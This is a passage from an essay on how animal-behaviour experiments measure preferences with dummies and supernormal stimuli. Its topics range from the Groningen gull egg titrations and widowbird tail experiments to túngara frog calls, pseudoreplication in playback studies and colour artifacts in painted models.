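The preference for green is harder to reconcile with the older work. Noble and Lehrman cite Goethe's finding that herring gulls hesitated before sitting on green eggs, as they did with yellow and blue ones. Goethe's green may have differed from the one used in Groningen, and sitting on a strange clutch is different from choosing between two eggs on the nest rim. Nobody can settle this from the monograph, because, as Delius complained, Baerends and Drent didn't match their paints to the colour scale they had used to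 describe real eggs. We therefore can't tell whether any herring gulls lay eggs of the preferred green.

In the monograph, colour and speckling both changed which egg the gulls retrieved. This contradicts the University of Groningen museum's page on Baerends' eggs, which says the gulls cared about size and shape but hardly at all about colour or spots. The museum may have shortened a finding that size mattered more than colour or speckling.

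The Groningen group also made dummies that differed from the standard in several features at once, and found that size, shape, colour and speckling each added separately to the total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that green is worth 1.5 steps over brown and dense speckling is worth 1 step over sparse speckling. If the features add up, a green, densely speckled dummy should be worth 2.5 steps more than a brown, sparsely speckled one of the same size. If speckles mattered only on a brown background, the combination would be worth only 1.5. The experimenter can test the prediction with one more titration. If such predictions keep coming true, a few measurements are enough to predict the value of many eggs that nobody has built. For example, five colours, five sizes, four speckle patterns and three shapes make 300 different eggs, but 13 comparisons with one standard egg are enough to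 predict the value of them all.

Whether the effects of features add up can depend on how the experimenter defines a step in size. For example, a green egg of 70 mm might tie with a brown one of 84 mm, and a green egg of 100 mm with a brown one of 120 mm. In millimetres, green is worth 14 in the first pair and 20 in the second, so colour seems to matter more in large eggs. But the same choices can also be described in proportions, in which case green is worth a 20% increase in length in both pairs, and the effect of colour adds to the effect of size.

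Because the effects of the features add up, an experimenter can make a dummy that gulls prefer to a real egg by combining the preferred value of each feature. The Groningen dummy was one and a half times as long as a real egg, had normal proportions, and was green with dense, dark speckles. Delius described it as "clearly supernormal" compared with real eggs. Various theories try to explain why gulls prefer features that differ from those of their own eggs, but the measurement doesn't depend on any of them.

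### Fear, habit and imperfect copies

Baerends and Drent found that the birds generally preferred larger eggs, but also had a weaker tendency to prefer eggs of normal size. From watching the birds, they attributed this second tendency to fear of the larger dummies. Size is therefore an imperfect scale, since it works best if a larger egg is always more attractive.

Fear could produce a preference for normal size. Suppose that an egg gains one point of attraction with every step in size, but beyond a certain size also loses two points per step because it frightens the gull. The total then rises up to that size and falls after it. If fear sets in just above the size of egg the gull is used to, the gull will prefer the normal egg. Bolder gulls would still prefer larger eggs, so the average over all the birds would show attraction generally rising with size, along with a weaker preference for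 middle sizes. The preference for normal size would then be a result of fear rather than a separate taste, and it should fade as the birds get used to large dummies.

The same difficulty came up in tests of eggshell removal by black-headed gulls, which carry the empty shell away from the nest soon after a chick hatches. Tinbergen, Broekhuysen and colleagues (1962), in *Egg Shell Removal By the Black-Headed Gull, Larus Ridibundus L*, tested which objects the gulls would treat as a shell. Very large dummies frightened the gulls, much as the head with white "food" in its bill had frightened Hailman's chicks.

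In a titration, fear of an oversized dummy can hide the tie completely. If the favoured side is worth four steps and fear sets in at three, the gull will never switch, however much the experimenter enlarges the right-hand dummy. The experimenter can avoid this by shrinking the dummy on the favoured side instead. A difference of four steps between two eggs that are both smaller than normal tests the same bias without frightening the gull.

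Experience also changed the preferences. After the Groningen group made gulls incubate peculiar dummies, the birds preferred to retrieve dummies of that kind, unless this went against one of their strong spontaneous preferences (Kruijt wrote the monograph's chapter on experience). This complicates repeated tests on one bird, since a gull that sits on a yellow egg for an afternoon may prefer yellow more strongly the next day. The experimenter can reduce this effect by removing each dummy soon after the gull has rolled it in.

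Side preferences can come from the tests themselves. Noble and Lehrman put a deep nest and a shallow one on either side of a gull's usual place, with identical eggs in each. The gull sat on the shallow nest, fidgeted for ten minutes, and moved to the deep one. When they swapped the nests, it went straight to where the deep nest had been, found the shallow one there, and moved again after about ten seconds. This happened every time they repeated the test. The gull couldn't tell the nests apart by sight, but it remembered where the good one had been. A gull that has just rolled in an attractive egg from the left may look to the left first in the next trial, which would change the value of *b* that the whole calculation depends on.

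The last complication is that the gulls found the standard dummies, which Baerends and Drent had painted to imitate real eggs, less attractive than real eggs. Delius thought that the monograph did not explain this adequately. Noble and Lehrman had run into the same problem forty years earlier. Their plaster copies had the size and nearly the weight of real eggs and closely resembled them in colour and pattern, but the gulls chose real eggs over them in all six tests. Yet the same gulls readily accepted other laughing gulls' eggs that were plainly lighter or darker than their own. Noble and Lehrman suspected texture or smell, but had no evidence for either. Gulls' eyes also differ from ours, so the paint may have looked different to them from a real shell.

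If every dummy loses the same amount of appeal for being made of the wrong material, the loss cancels out when the experimenter compares a green dummy with a brown one. It does not cancel out in comparisons with real eggs, so gulls that prefer a large green dummy to the standard dummy may not prefer it to a real egg. The Groningen group compared its large green dummy with real eggs, and the gulls preferred the dummy despite its material. They therefore probably liked its size and colour even more than its lead over a real egg suggests.

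### What retrieval measures

Titration shows which of two eggs a gull is quicker to bring back to the nest, but other responses to eggs can follow different rules. Noble and Lehrman found that unusual colours disrupted retrieval more than brooding. Laughing gulls would sit on a clutch of all-blue eggs in their own nest, but when one normal egg and one blue egg lay 5 cm outside an empty nest, the gull rolled in only the normal one. It may have left the blue egg partly because it had already retrieved the normal one, since a gull with an egg under it is less inclined to fetch another.

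The difference between what a bird retrieves and what it keeps can be sharper. American coots, marsh birds that often lay in each other's nests, throw out or bury many of the foreign eggs they find. Science Trends' *The Push-Me-Pull-Me Allure Of Bird Eggs* describes work by Lyon and Shizuka in which birds fetched objects from outside the nest and then rejected the same objects inside it. An experimenter who measured only retrieval would conclude that the birds wanted these objects.

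Baerends and Drent compared egg retrieval with herring gulls' behaviour in other situations, and concluded that the features they most prefer in an egg are largely specific to incubation. Herring gulls also eat eggs, and *Field Experiments On the Adaptive Significance of Avian Eggshell Pigmentation* cites a 1958 test in which Kruijt laid out simulated nests away from the colony, some with speckled eggs and some with plain ones. Herring gulls robbed both at the same rate. Speckles therefore make an egg more attractive to an incubating gull but make no measurable difference to one looking for food, although they may also have hidden the eggs too little for the test to detect.

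The preferred egg doesn't look like a herring gull's own egg, and Delius pointed out that there is little reason why it should. Natural selection has put herring gulls under no pressure to recognise their eggs precisely. Murres do need to recognise theirs, because they lay on bare ledges packed with other murres. Noble and Lehrman report that when R. A. Johnson switched the eggs of three neighbouring murres, each bird rolled its own egg back. Delius was surprised that the gulls' preferences were so definite when they were so arbitrary.

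### Playing chess with the gulls

Testing every dummy against every other in a fixed order would take an enormous number of trials, most of them uninformative. In the invented example, a brown dummy of the same size on the right never wins, so the experimenter would learn nothing about green by repeating that trial fifty times. Baerends and Drent instead used a method they called "playing chess with the gulls". They chose each pair based on what the gull had just done, looking for the point where it would switch.

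They argued that titration was better than mass screening, in which the experimenter gives many birds the same fixed set of tests and adds up the scores. Delius found their argument cogent. The invented gulls with a strong side bias show one reason they might be right. Adding up the choices of birds that favour the left and birds that favour the right can hide a real preference, while titrating each bird separately recovers it.

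But Delius also found that the monograph doesn't explain the procedure well enough for someone else to repeat it. The published test protocols suggested "a good deal of arbitrariness" to him. He partly excused this because he thought good ethologists usually do better than standard methods. The objection is more serious than his tone suggests, because an experimenter who decides after each choice which pair to offer next, and when to stop, can keep testing when a result looks wrong and stop when it looks right, without meaning to cheat. Tinbergen looked for a mistake only when black beat red, and an experimenter without fixed rules faces the same temptation at every trial.

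Writing the rule down in advance removes most of the problem and keeps the efficiency. The experimenter might enlarge the right-hand dummy by one step whenever the gull takes the left-hand one, shrink it by one step whenever the gull takes the right-hand one, and stop after the fourth change of direction. A gull with a bias of two steps might see right-hand dummies that are 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 steps larger than the left-hand one. The series changes direction at 3, 1, 3 and 1, and the average of these, 2, is the estimate of the bias. Anyone can repeat this procedure, and it requires no decisions during the test.

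In 1984 Delius suggested another remedy, which he wrote could still be applied to the old data. He wondered whether "a modern scaling program" would describe the preferences more briefly than the monograph's many complicated tables. Such a program gives every dummy a value and every gull a side bias, calculates from these how likely the gull was to take each dummy in each trial, and adjusts the values and biases until they fit the recorded choices as well as possible. It can use trials from even a haphazard sequence, but it can't make up for pairs that the experimenter never offered.

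## How far preferences run past the natural range

On average, the Groningen gulls preferred larger eggs up to the largest size tested, which was twice the normal length, although fear of the biggest eggs held some birds back. A response gradient is *peaked* if the response falls again beyond some value, and *open-ended* if it is still rising at the most extreme value tested. An open-ended gradient may turn out to be peaked if more extreme values are tested.

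An experimenter can exaggerate a feature the animal already encounters, such as the length of a tail, or add one its species lacks, such as a crest. With a familiar feature, the experimenter can start at the natural value and make dummies that differ from it by increasing amounts. An added feature has no natural value to start from, and the animal may like it, ignore it or avoid it.

### Exaggerating a familiar feature

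The silver-washed fritillary is a large orange butterfly with black markings, and the male courts the female while both are flying. *Silver-washed fritillary courtship behaviour* (2020) describes how he swoops down and then darts up in front of her, so that the scent glands on his forewings brush her antennae. But first he has to notice her, and from a distance she looks like a patch of orange that flickers as her wings beat.

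The German ethologist Dietrich Magnus studied butterfly courtship by replacing the female with a rotating drum patterned in orange and black. The drum could flicker much faster than any female can beat her wings. In results he published in 1958, the males' response rose with the flicker rate far beyond the natural wingbeat. It stopped rising only near the rate at which the drum becomes a steady blur to a butterfly's eye. Magnus could not have found a peak beyond that rate, because all faster drums look the same to the butterfly.

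Turning a striped drum faster raises both its flicker rate and the speed of its surface, so an experimenter has to separate the two. The flicker rate is the number of orange stripes multiplied by the number of turns per second. A drum with four stripes turning ten times a second flickers 40 times a second, as does one with eight stripes turning five times a second. If males respond equally to both, they are responding to the flicker and not to the speed of the surface.

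Not all insects have an open-ended preference for flicker. In male green bottle flies, the preference peaks at an intermediate rate. They landed more often on a black sphere with a light pulsing 178 or 250 times a second than on one with a steady light, but showed no clear preference for lights pulsing 110 or 290 times a second.

Female sticklebacks prefer males bigger than any they could meet. Rowland (1989), in *Mate choice and the supernormality effect in female sticklebacks (Gasterosteus aculeatus)*, offered females from Long Island two epoxy males of the same shape, one 50 mm long and the other 75 mm, which is 25% longer than the largest males in their population. Females take little interest in a male that doesn't move, so Rowland hung the dummies from opposite ends of a beam, which a motor turned four times a minute. Both dummies moved in the same circle at the same speed, so neither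 could court more vigorously.

A receptive female follows a courting male closely, and Rowland timed how long each of 27 females followed each dummy in ten minutes. On average they followed the larger dummy for 78 seconds and the smaller one for 35. Nearly all the females spent some time with each dummy, but only three spent longer behind the smaller one. Eager and reluctant females divided their time in much the same way, spending about 2.06 seconds behind the large dummy for every second behind the small one.

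Rowland compared this figure, 2.06, with the ratios between the dummies' measurements. The larger dummy was 1.5 times as long and had 3.35 times the volume, but its outline covered 2.12 times the area from the side and 2.13 times from the front. Only the area ratios fell within the margin of error around 2.06, so females may judge a male by how much of their view he fills. This inference rests on a single pair of dummies, and any other quantity that roughly doubled between them would fit equally well. Rowland allowed for this by suggesting that females use area as a cue, "or one closely correlated with it".

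With only two sizes, Rowland couldn't tell whether the preference has a peak. He thought female choice was unlikely to set an upper limit on male size unless males became too large for a female's eyes to take in (for which he cited Magnus) or became frightening. He also described an older comparison of two neighbouring populations in the Queen Charlotte Islands, off western Canada. Males averaged 51 mm in one and 80 mm in the other, and females from the population with small males preferred the large ones. This step in size is slightly bigger than Rowland's and still shows no peak, although live males from two populations may differ in more than size.

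Female choice is harder to test in the wild, where the experimenter can't use a motor to present two males. The male long-tailed widowbird of African grasslands is black with red shoulder patches and a tail about half a metre long, and the female is small and drab. Andersson (1982), in *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird*, used live males as dummies by changing the length of their tails. According to Knowledge (XXG)'s encyclopedia article *Long-tailed widowbird*, he sorted 36 males into nine groups of four with similar tail lengths and territory quality. In each group he picked one male at random, cut its tail to about 14 cm, and glued the removed feathers onto another male's tail, lengthening it by about 25 cm.

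The other two males in each group were controls. Andersson put coloured rings on one and left its tail alone. He cut the other's tail and glued it back at its original length. He told Sridhar (2017), in *Revisiting Andersson 1982*, that he had planned to use only the ringed birds as controls but worried that the cutting and gluing might itself have an effect. With both controls, he could tell whether females were responding to tail length or to signs of the operation.

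Females nest in the territory of the male they mate with, so Andersson searched the grass every week and counted the nests. He subtracted each male's count before the operation from his count afterwards, so that unusually good territories would not distort the result. The males' success did not differ significantly beforehand, according to Stanford University's *Sexual Selection*. Afterwards, males with lengthened tails gained the most new nests and those with shortened tails the fewest. Males with shortened tails held their territories as long as the others, so the tail seems to matter more to females than to rivals. The nest counts show where females settled but not who fathered their chicks, because DNA paternity tests were not yet available.

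Andersson's experiment included only one tail length beyond the natural range. Like a test with a single giant egg, it shows only that the length females like most is above about 62 cm, the midpoint between the normal and lengthened tails. Their preference could peak at 65 cm or at a metre. Testing a 100 cm tail would have helped to narrow this down, if males could still fly with one.

Comparisons of related species suggest that females often prefer tails much longer than those males have. *Tail Ornamentation, Size Dimorphism and Wing Length in the Genus Euplectes (Ploceinae)* (Andersson and Andersson, 1994) gives widowbird tail lengths from 7 cm in the fan-tailed widowbird to half a metre in the long-tailed. A longer tail creates more drag, which makes flying harder. A 2009 abstract in *Weaver news* by Prager and Staffan Andersson, who also worked on the 1994 paper, describes female preferences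 for supernormal tails across the whole group, even though the males' tails differ enormously. An experimenter therefore can't infer the tail length females prefer from the length of the males' tails.

In 1992, Michael Ryan, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, and Anne Keddy-Hector surveyed studies of female choice in many kinds of animals. They concluded that when females choose males by a trait, they usually prefer more of it than the average male has. The widowbirds and sticklebacks fit this pattern. But biologists tend to study conspicuous ornaments, so the survey is a better guide to long tails and loud calls than to traits in general.

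### When the gradient levels off

A response can also level off instead of falling. According to *Development of Communication Behaviour*, male túngara frogs, a small species of the American tropics, call with a "whine" that falls in pitch over about 300 milliseconds, and can add one to seven much shorter bursts called "chucks". Females show about a fivefold preference for a whine with chucks over a whine alone.

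Ryan and his colleagues played calls with different numbers of chucks from two sides of a cage and recorded which side each female approached. Live Science's *Female Brainpower Limits Male's Showy Traits* reports that females were equally likely to approach either side when the numbers differed only slightly. They also lost the ability to tell calls apart as the calls became more elaborate, according to UT Austin's *Females can place limits on evolution of attractive features in males* (2011).

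Females would behave like this if they compared calls by proportion. Two chucks are 100% more than one, but seven are only 17% more than six. A male who adds a seventh chuck therefore gains very little, even if any female who could hear the difference would prefer seven chucks to six.

A flat gradient may mean that the animal does not want any more of the feature, or that it cannot detect the difference between neighbouring values. An experimenter can find out which by testing values further apart. Suppose females choose equally between five chucks and six, and equally between six and seven. If they still prefer seven to four, the preference is rising and the steps were too small for them to detect. If they also choose equally between four and seven, but can tell the two apart in some other test, they probably do not want more chucks.

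Other features can affect whether the animal detects a difference. Male green swordtails have a long extension of the lower tail fin, called a sword, with a black edge. In *The perceptual effects of signal components*, Caves and Kelley (2025) showed females animated males of different sizes, with and without the black edge, and found that the edge is crucial for telling sizes apart. A dummy without the edge could therefore produce a flat gradient even in a species that prefers longer swords, because the edge makes the length easy to see.

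### Adding a feature the species lacks

Zebra finches and long-tailed finches have no crests, and neither do their close relatives. Burley and Symanski (1998), in *A Taste for the Beautiful*, fitted birds of both species with artificial white crests and found that the opposite sex preferred them to birds without crests. The preference was no weaker after 12 weeks, the longest period they tested, which suggests it was not just temporary curiosity about an unfamiliar object.

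In a separate experiment, female zebra finches reared by ordinary parents chose males with red leg bands over males with white crests. Females whose parents had worn crests made the opposite choice, so early experience can reverse the order of preference. A test that offers only a crested bird and a plain one doesn't measure how much crests matter compared with other features.

The platyfish is a small freshwater fish in the same genus as the swordtails, but its males have no swords. Basolo (1990), in *Female Preference Predates the Evolution of the Sword in Swordtail Fish*, attached artificial swords to male platyfish, and females preferred these males to males without swords. She argued that swords evolved in swordtails because females already preferred them.

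Part of this argument depends on the family tree. According to *Comprehensive phylogenetic analysis of all species of swordtails and platies*, the sword arose in the common ancestor of the whole genus, and the platyfish later lost it. If so, female platyfish may have kept a preference from when their males had swords. But females of *Priapella olmecae*, from a swordless group outside the genus, also prefer males with artificial swords. Ord (2026), in *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation*, concludes that later analyses still support Basolo. Whatever the preference's origin, a living female platyfish is unlikely to have seen a male with a sword, so the preference is latent.

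Ord argues that female platyfish have no taste for swords as such but prefer large males, and that growing a sword is an easier way for a male to look longer than growing a bigger body. If he is right, Basolo exaggerated a feature already familiar to the female rather than adding a new one. Ord also cites an experiment in which researchers digitally added swords to videos of male mollies, another related fish, and females preferred these males to ordinary ones.

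*Priapella* does not fit this explanation well, because its females show no preference for larger bodies and respond much more strongly to sword length than to body size. Size may explain the platyfish's choice but not the success of every sworded male. An experimenter could test this by giving females a choice between a male with a 15 mm sword and a male without one whose body is 15 mm longer. If females like only apparent length, they should choose the two about equally often. If they still prefer the sword, something else about it attracts them, such as its colour or its position on the fin.

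The túngara frogs had much less specific preferences. In 2010 Ryan, Ximena Bernal and Stanley Rand reported adding other sounds to a plain whine, including sounds made by other frog species and by predators, and artificial sounds that no frog would hear in nature. Many of these made the whine more attractive, but none made it more attractive than a whine with a natural chuck, so the females' general liking for an extra sound didn't lead to a supernormal call in these tests.

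### Additions that animals ignored or disliked

The crest and sword experiments would show little about animals' tastes if animals preferred anything unusual. The best evidence that they don't is the long list of additions that failed to attract them. Burley and Symanski report that finches did not prefer the other crest colours that researchers had studied. An experimenter who had tried only those colours would have concluded that finches have no latent preference for crests.

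Basolo (2002), in *Female discrimination against sworded males in a poeciliid fish*, repeated the sword test on *Heterandria bimaculata*, another swordless relative of the swordtails. The females preferred males without swords. Lengthening the sword did not change this preference, so they seem to have objected to its presence rather than its size. The result also counts against a general rule that any fish will prefer a male whose sword makes him look bigger. Basolo suggested that existing biases can work against a new trait even if females of related species favour a similar one. Platyfish reactions to a sword therefore can't be assumed to hold for *Heterandria*, which has to be tested separately.

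In the 2010 tests, a few added sounds made the whine less attractive to frogs. Bernal and colleagues had reported in 2007 that adding sounds associated with predators to a whine with chucks made it less attractive relative to a plain whine. In the Groningen experiments, an egg's attractiveness to gulls was roughly the sum of the effects of its features, but the 2007 result suggests that an unfamiliar feature may not add a fixed amount to every stimulus. For example, a sound that makes a plain call more attractive might make an elaborate one seem dangerous.

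Animals may also be indifferent to a quality that is obvious and pleasant to the experimenter. Many people like consonance, the smooth sound of two notes whose frequencies form a simple ratio such as 3 to 2. Ryan and his colleagues tested whether female túngara frogs share this taste and found no preference for human consonance (*Harmonic calls and indifferent females*, 2014).

New courtship traits probably often fail to attract mates in nature. Nautilus' *The Mate Selection Trapdoor* (2017) describes them as attempts at beauty that choosers mostly reject, though an occasional one triggers a hidden preference. An experimenter who reports only the successes would make hidden preferences look far more common than they are. For example, if females favour one of ten crests tested and only that result is reported, the preference is real, but readers will overestimate the chance that females will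 favour an eleventh.

### The search problem

An experimenter can find a latent preference only along a dimension that the experiment varies. Rowland's two dummies could not show whether female sticklebacks would like a male with a crest, and Burley and Symanski's crests could not show whether finches would like longer legs. Researchers have chosen which dimensions to vary in quite different ways.

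Some experiments start from the animal's own signals. Magnus varied the flicker that a courting male fritillary already follows. Rowland varied body size, which female sticklebacks use to choose mates, partly because male sticklebacks had already preferred oversized dummy females. Andersson had watched long-tailed skuas display their tail feathers in Lapland, and later wanted to test the peacock's train. When he visited Sri Lanka in 1979, he found that the peacocks displayed in jungle with elephants and wild buffalo, so he turned to widowbirds, which seemed more manageable. He first practised gluing feathers in the laboratory. Theory had some influence on which feature he studied, but the practical and safety limits on gluing feathers mattered a good deal.

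Researchers can look to related species for features that the animal's own signals don't include. Basolo put swords like those of swordtails on fish from a related species that has none. This method is good at finding preferences that a group of species may share, but it can suggest only ornaments that have already evolved in related species.

An accident can also suggest which dimension to test. Ornithologists put coloured bands on birds' legs to tell individuals apart, and Nancy Burley found that the colour changed how attractive zebra finches were to each other. No theory of finch courtship would have suggested testing plastic leg bands. Biologists had been changing the finches' attractiveness without knowing it, and could have mistaken the effect of the bands for a difference between the birds.

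A researcher can also begin with a guess about where a preference comes from. Rodd et al. (2002) suspected that female guppies like orange males because guppies are attracted to orange objects in general. If so, both sexes should approach orange objects unrelated to mating, and this attraction should be stronger in populations where females more strongly prefer orange males. They offered wild guppies in Trinidad small painted discs in several colours. Ord describes the orange of male guppies as exploiting a bias for coloured food. A hypothesis like this lets an experimenter test a preference with a very simple dummy before building an elaborate one.

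Researchers can also search in stages. A project on the American goldfinch, listed on the grants database Grantome, was to test natural variation in the birds' traits, then slight exaggerations of those traits, and finally artificial traits that goldfinches lack. The outcome becomes less certain as the traits move further from nature. Researchers can use the early stages to check that the test detects preferences before they trust a negative result from the later ones.

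Testing every possible dummy is not practical. Suppose an experimenter can think of 20 features and wants to try five values of each. Testing each value singly takes 100 dummies. The features form 190 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, so testing every pair takes 4,750 dummies. If the features' effects add up, as they did for the gulls, the experimenter can skip most of the pairs, but additivity doesn't help find a feature that isn't on the list.

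The list also depends on human senses. An experimenter who judged gulls' bills only by eye would never have added ultraviolet, which Ross-Smith tested. Researchers can now use computers to search some sets of options far more widely, as they do with text and images for language models, but they still have to decide what the program may change.

The limits of a search also affect how to report a negative result. Ryan and his colleagues tested whether túngara frogs prefer consonant sounds and found that they do not. Concluding that the frogs have no other latent preferences for sounds would require a search that nobody has made. Experimenters can make clear what they searched by listing every feature, value and combination they tried, including the ones the animals ignored, so that the next researcher knows where to look.

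## Checking that a choice reflects a preference

Burley and Symanski's finches chose mates with white crests, but those choices alone don't show that finches prefer white crests. The birds might have liked something else about those particular crests, such as a sheen that people can't see. The preference might affect only courtship, or be so weak that a short extra flight would have put the birds off. Unequal exposure, fear and learning can also distort choices, as they did in the gull experiments. Even an experimenter who allows for all three can draw the wrong conclusion from a single dummy.

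### One dummy for many birds

This problem was widespread in birdsong research. To learn how a male defends his territory, researchers play a recorded song from a loudspeaker, as a stand-in for a rival, and watch what he does. In *Design of Song Playback Experiments*, the American ornithologist Donald Kroodsma (1986) made up an experiment that combined the faults of several published ones. It concerned the blue-winged warbler, which has one type of song that is much the same everywhere and another that varies from place to place.

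Kroodsma's imaginary researcher wants to know whether male warblers can tell local songs from foreign ones. He records one song of each type in Amherst, Massachusetts, and one of each in Millbrook, New York. He then plays the Amherst and Millbrook versions alternately from two speakers 20 metres apart to ten Amherst males, twice each. The males distinguish the two versions of the second type but not of the first, so he concludes that the warblers recognise dialects in only one of their song types.

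The conclusion is about dialects, but the males heard only one recording from each place. The Millbrook recording might have had more background noise or been unusually short. One of the ten males heard his own song as the local one, and several heard a neighbour's. Hearing either can change how strongly a bird responds. Kroodsma's ideal was a different tape for every playback, but he wanted at least four or five tapes for 20 playbacks, so that one odd song could not decide the result.

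This mistake is called *pseudoreplication*. *Pseudoreplication in playback experiments, revisited a decade later* (Kroodsma, Byers and colleagues, 2001) defines it as testing statistically for the effect of a treatment that the experimenter has not repeated, or has repeated in ways that are not independent. The imaginary researcher does both, because he has only one recording per dialect and counts 20 playbacks to ten birds as 20 independent results.

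Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether gulls prefer green eggs to brown ones. She paints one dummy green and one brown, offers the pair to 40 gulls, and 30 of them choose the green one. If gulls liked both dummies equally, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about one experiment in 450, so they almost certainly prefer this green dummy to this brown one. But the green paint may have dried more smoothly, and the gulls may have chosen the green dummy for its smoothness. Testing another 400 gulls with the same two dummies would not show whether they were choosing by colour or by smoothness.

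Suppose that colour makes no difference, so that on average half the gulls take the green dummy. Suppose also that accidental differences in paint and wood typically shift this share by 15 percentage points, up or down, in any particular pair of dummies. The table shows how far the experimenter's result would typically fall from the true 50%.

| Pairs of dummies | Gulls per pair | Typical error in the share taking green |
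|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 17 points |
| 1 | 400 | 15 points |
| 5 | 8 | 10 points |
| 20 | 2 | 8 points |
| 40 | 1 | 8 points |

With a single pair of dummies, a split of 30 to 10 or more uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven, although the statistical test gives a probability of one in 450. Adding 360 gulls barely reduces this error, while painting four more pairs removes much of it.

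With one pair, nothing in the data looks wrong. With five pairs and eight gulls for each, the experimenter might find that 8, 7, 2, 6 and 1 gulls took the green dummy, which would show that the result depends on the pair. A real preference for green should produce a similar lead in nearly every pair. She should also count pairs rather than gulls when she works out how surprising the result is. If colour doesn't matter, gulls will still favour the same colour in all five pairs one time in 16, so five is a bare minimum. With eight pairs, that happens one time in 128.

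### The dispute over pseudoreplication

Not everyone accepted the criticism. In 1989, Catchpole and Searcy debated with Kroodsma how serious the problem was, and Kroodsma defended his position in *Inappropriate experimental designs impede progress in bioacoustic research*. Twenty years later, Schank and Koehnle argued in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem* that the whole idea of pseudoreplication rests on a misunderstanding of statistical independence.

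Their best example concerns fish that share a pond. They argued that measurements of the fish are independent because a researcher can't predict the size of one fish by measuring another. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert, who introduced the term pseudoreplication in 1984, replied that independence depends on the question. *Pseudoreplication capstone* (Hurlbert, 2010) describes two plots of land, one sprayed with herbicide. Insect counts from several spots in each plot are independent evidence on whether the plots differ, but not on whether the herbicide caused the difference, because the plots may have differed before the spraying.

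Hurlbert's answer seems right, and it also applies to the 40 gulls. Their choices are independent evidence about two pieces of wood, but not about the colours green and brown. The criticism is milder than it first sounds, because Hurlbert regards pseudoreplication as an error of analysis and interpretation, not of design. An experimenter may use a single pair of dummies if she draws conclusions only about that pair.

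Richard Coss, the only invited commentator who broadly agreed with Schank and Koehnle, called the conventions about pseudoreplication "testable hypotheses". *Subspecies status and methods explain strength of response to local versus foreign* (Parker, Greig and colleagues, 2018) tested one of them using 57 playback studies of 44 songbird species. If a few recordings represent a dialect badly, studies that reuse them heavily should have more erratic results. Results were more erratic in studies that averaged at least four trials per recording. Studies that reused recordings less had results no more erratic than those with a new recording for every trial, much as 20 pairs of dummies do as well as 40 in the table.

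Parker and his co-workers found that birds responded more strongly to local songs than to foreign ones, whether or not the analysis corrected for pseudoreplication. The critics were right that individual studies were unreliable, but the general finding held because the studies together used many different recordings.

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by averaging several examples. In *Rapid song divergence leads to discordance between genetic distance and phenotypic characters*, researchers synthesised a song for one subspecies of an African bird from the average pitch and rate of 21 recordings, and a song for another subspecies from ten. An average song is unlikely to be odd in pitch or rate, but it can still be odd in some other way, such as a click that the software added, and every bird that hears the song will hear the click. Powell and Rosenthal (2017), in *What artifice can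 and cannot tell us about animal behavior*, admit to a similar weakness in their animated fish, many of which had a single photograph for the body's texture and a single path of movement.

### What the animal can see

A second dummy helps only if its faults differ from those of the first. If the experimenter mixes paint by eye, every copy can have the same fault. People have three types of colour receptor, while many birds have a fourth that responds to ultraviolet light. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the red patch on a gull's bill excites a bird's receptors for red, green, blue and ultraviolet at strengths of 60, 10, 5 and 30, and that a painted patch excites them at 60, 10, 5 and 4. The patches would look the same to a person, who lacks the fourth receptor, but different to the bird.

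If none of the dummies reflects ultraviolet, birds will prefer the natural object even to its best copy. This may be why the Groningen gulls preferred real eggs to the standard dummies, though nobody has shown it. If the green paint reflects ultraviolet and the brown doesn't, gulls that like ultraviolet will seem to like green. The experimenter can catch this by repeating the test with a filter that blocks ultraviolet. If the preference for green weakens, the colour that people see was not its only cause. Measuring the paints with an instrument that covers the bird's full visual range is better still, because it can reveal the problem before any bird is tested.

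A missing signal can also make an animal look indifferent. According to Powell and Rosenthal, many, perhaps most, experiments with live animals or solid models use lamps or materials that remove ultraviolet signals. A female who can't see the difference between two males under such a lamp may choose between them readily in daylight.

Screens make this worse, because they mix every colour from three lights chosen to suit human eyes. An experimenter could in principle rebalance the three for another species, but an animal's sensitivity to colour can shift with age and season. Liquid crystal screens also give off polarised light, whose waves vibrate in one direction. People barely notice the polarisation, but some fish, cuttlefish and mantis shrimps can see it. Powell and Rosenthal therefore advise researchers to use video for questions about movement and pattern, and to be very careful about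 using it for colour.

Sound is easier to copy. Ryan and Rand synthesised the túngara frog's call from 12 numbers that described it, and females could not tell the result from recordings of real males. But when a robotic frog inflates its throat, the mechanism makes noises that a female may respond to, and a researcher watching the throat may overlook them.

Powell and Rosenthal recommend comparing the animal's response to each artificial stimulus with its response to a live one of the same type, such as an animated blue male with a live blue male. They also suggest showing the empty screen or background alone, to check whether the animal is approaching the screen itself rather than choosing a mate.

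This check can't be done on supernormal dummies. An experimenter can compare a 70 mm wooden egg with a real one of the same length, but no herring gull lays a 140 mm egg to compare with the giant dummy. If the 70 mm copy does as well as the real egg, the paint and wood are probably good enough. The experimenter still needs other evidence that the gull takes the giant dummy for an egg, for instance that the gull sits on it as it would on its own egg.

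### Which response, and when

Even with a perfect dummy, an experimenter can read too much into the response. In Tinbergen and colleagues' tests of eggshell removal, black-headed gulls carried off dummies of every colour. They removed the most khaki dummies, which matched the normal background colour of their eggs, and white ones, but very few green ones. Herring gulls in Groningen, by contrast, rolled green eggs into their nests before any others.

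We can't conclude much from comparing the two results, because the species differ and the greens may differ too. But they do show how a score can be misread. A high retrieval score means that the gull wants the object in its nest, and a high removal score means that it wants the object out. Someone who mistook a table of removals for a table of preferences would wrongly conclude that black-headed gulls especially like khaki shells.

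Weight also affects whether a gull removes a shell, and the gull can judge it only by lifting the shell. Reed College (2006) describes how Tinbergen filled open shells with plaster, cotton wool or lead. Gulls removed the light ones. When a shell held enough lead to weigh as much as a chick, the gull started to pick it up but stopped immediately. According to Stanford University's *Empty Shells*, the gulls removed no shells of that weight. Leaving them makes sense because a heavy shell may still contain a chick. An experimenter who only placed painted eggs on nest rims would have had no reason to expect that weight could completely override colour and shape.

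The two responses are partly linked, probably because what a gull learns about its own eggs affects both what it retrieves and what it removes. In a pilot test, gulls that had incubated black eggs removed black shells more readily than other gulls did. Similarly, incubating odd dummies had changed what the Groningen gulls retrieved.

Two measures of the same behaviour can also give different results. In the playback studies, responses to local and foreign songs differed more clearly when researchers measured movement, such as how close the bird came to the speaker, than when they counted songs or calls. Parker and his co-workers had expected this, because males of some species sing less when they hear a rival and fly towards him instead. In those species, counting only songs could make an aggressive male seem calm.

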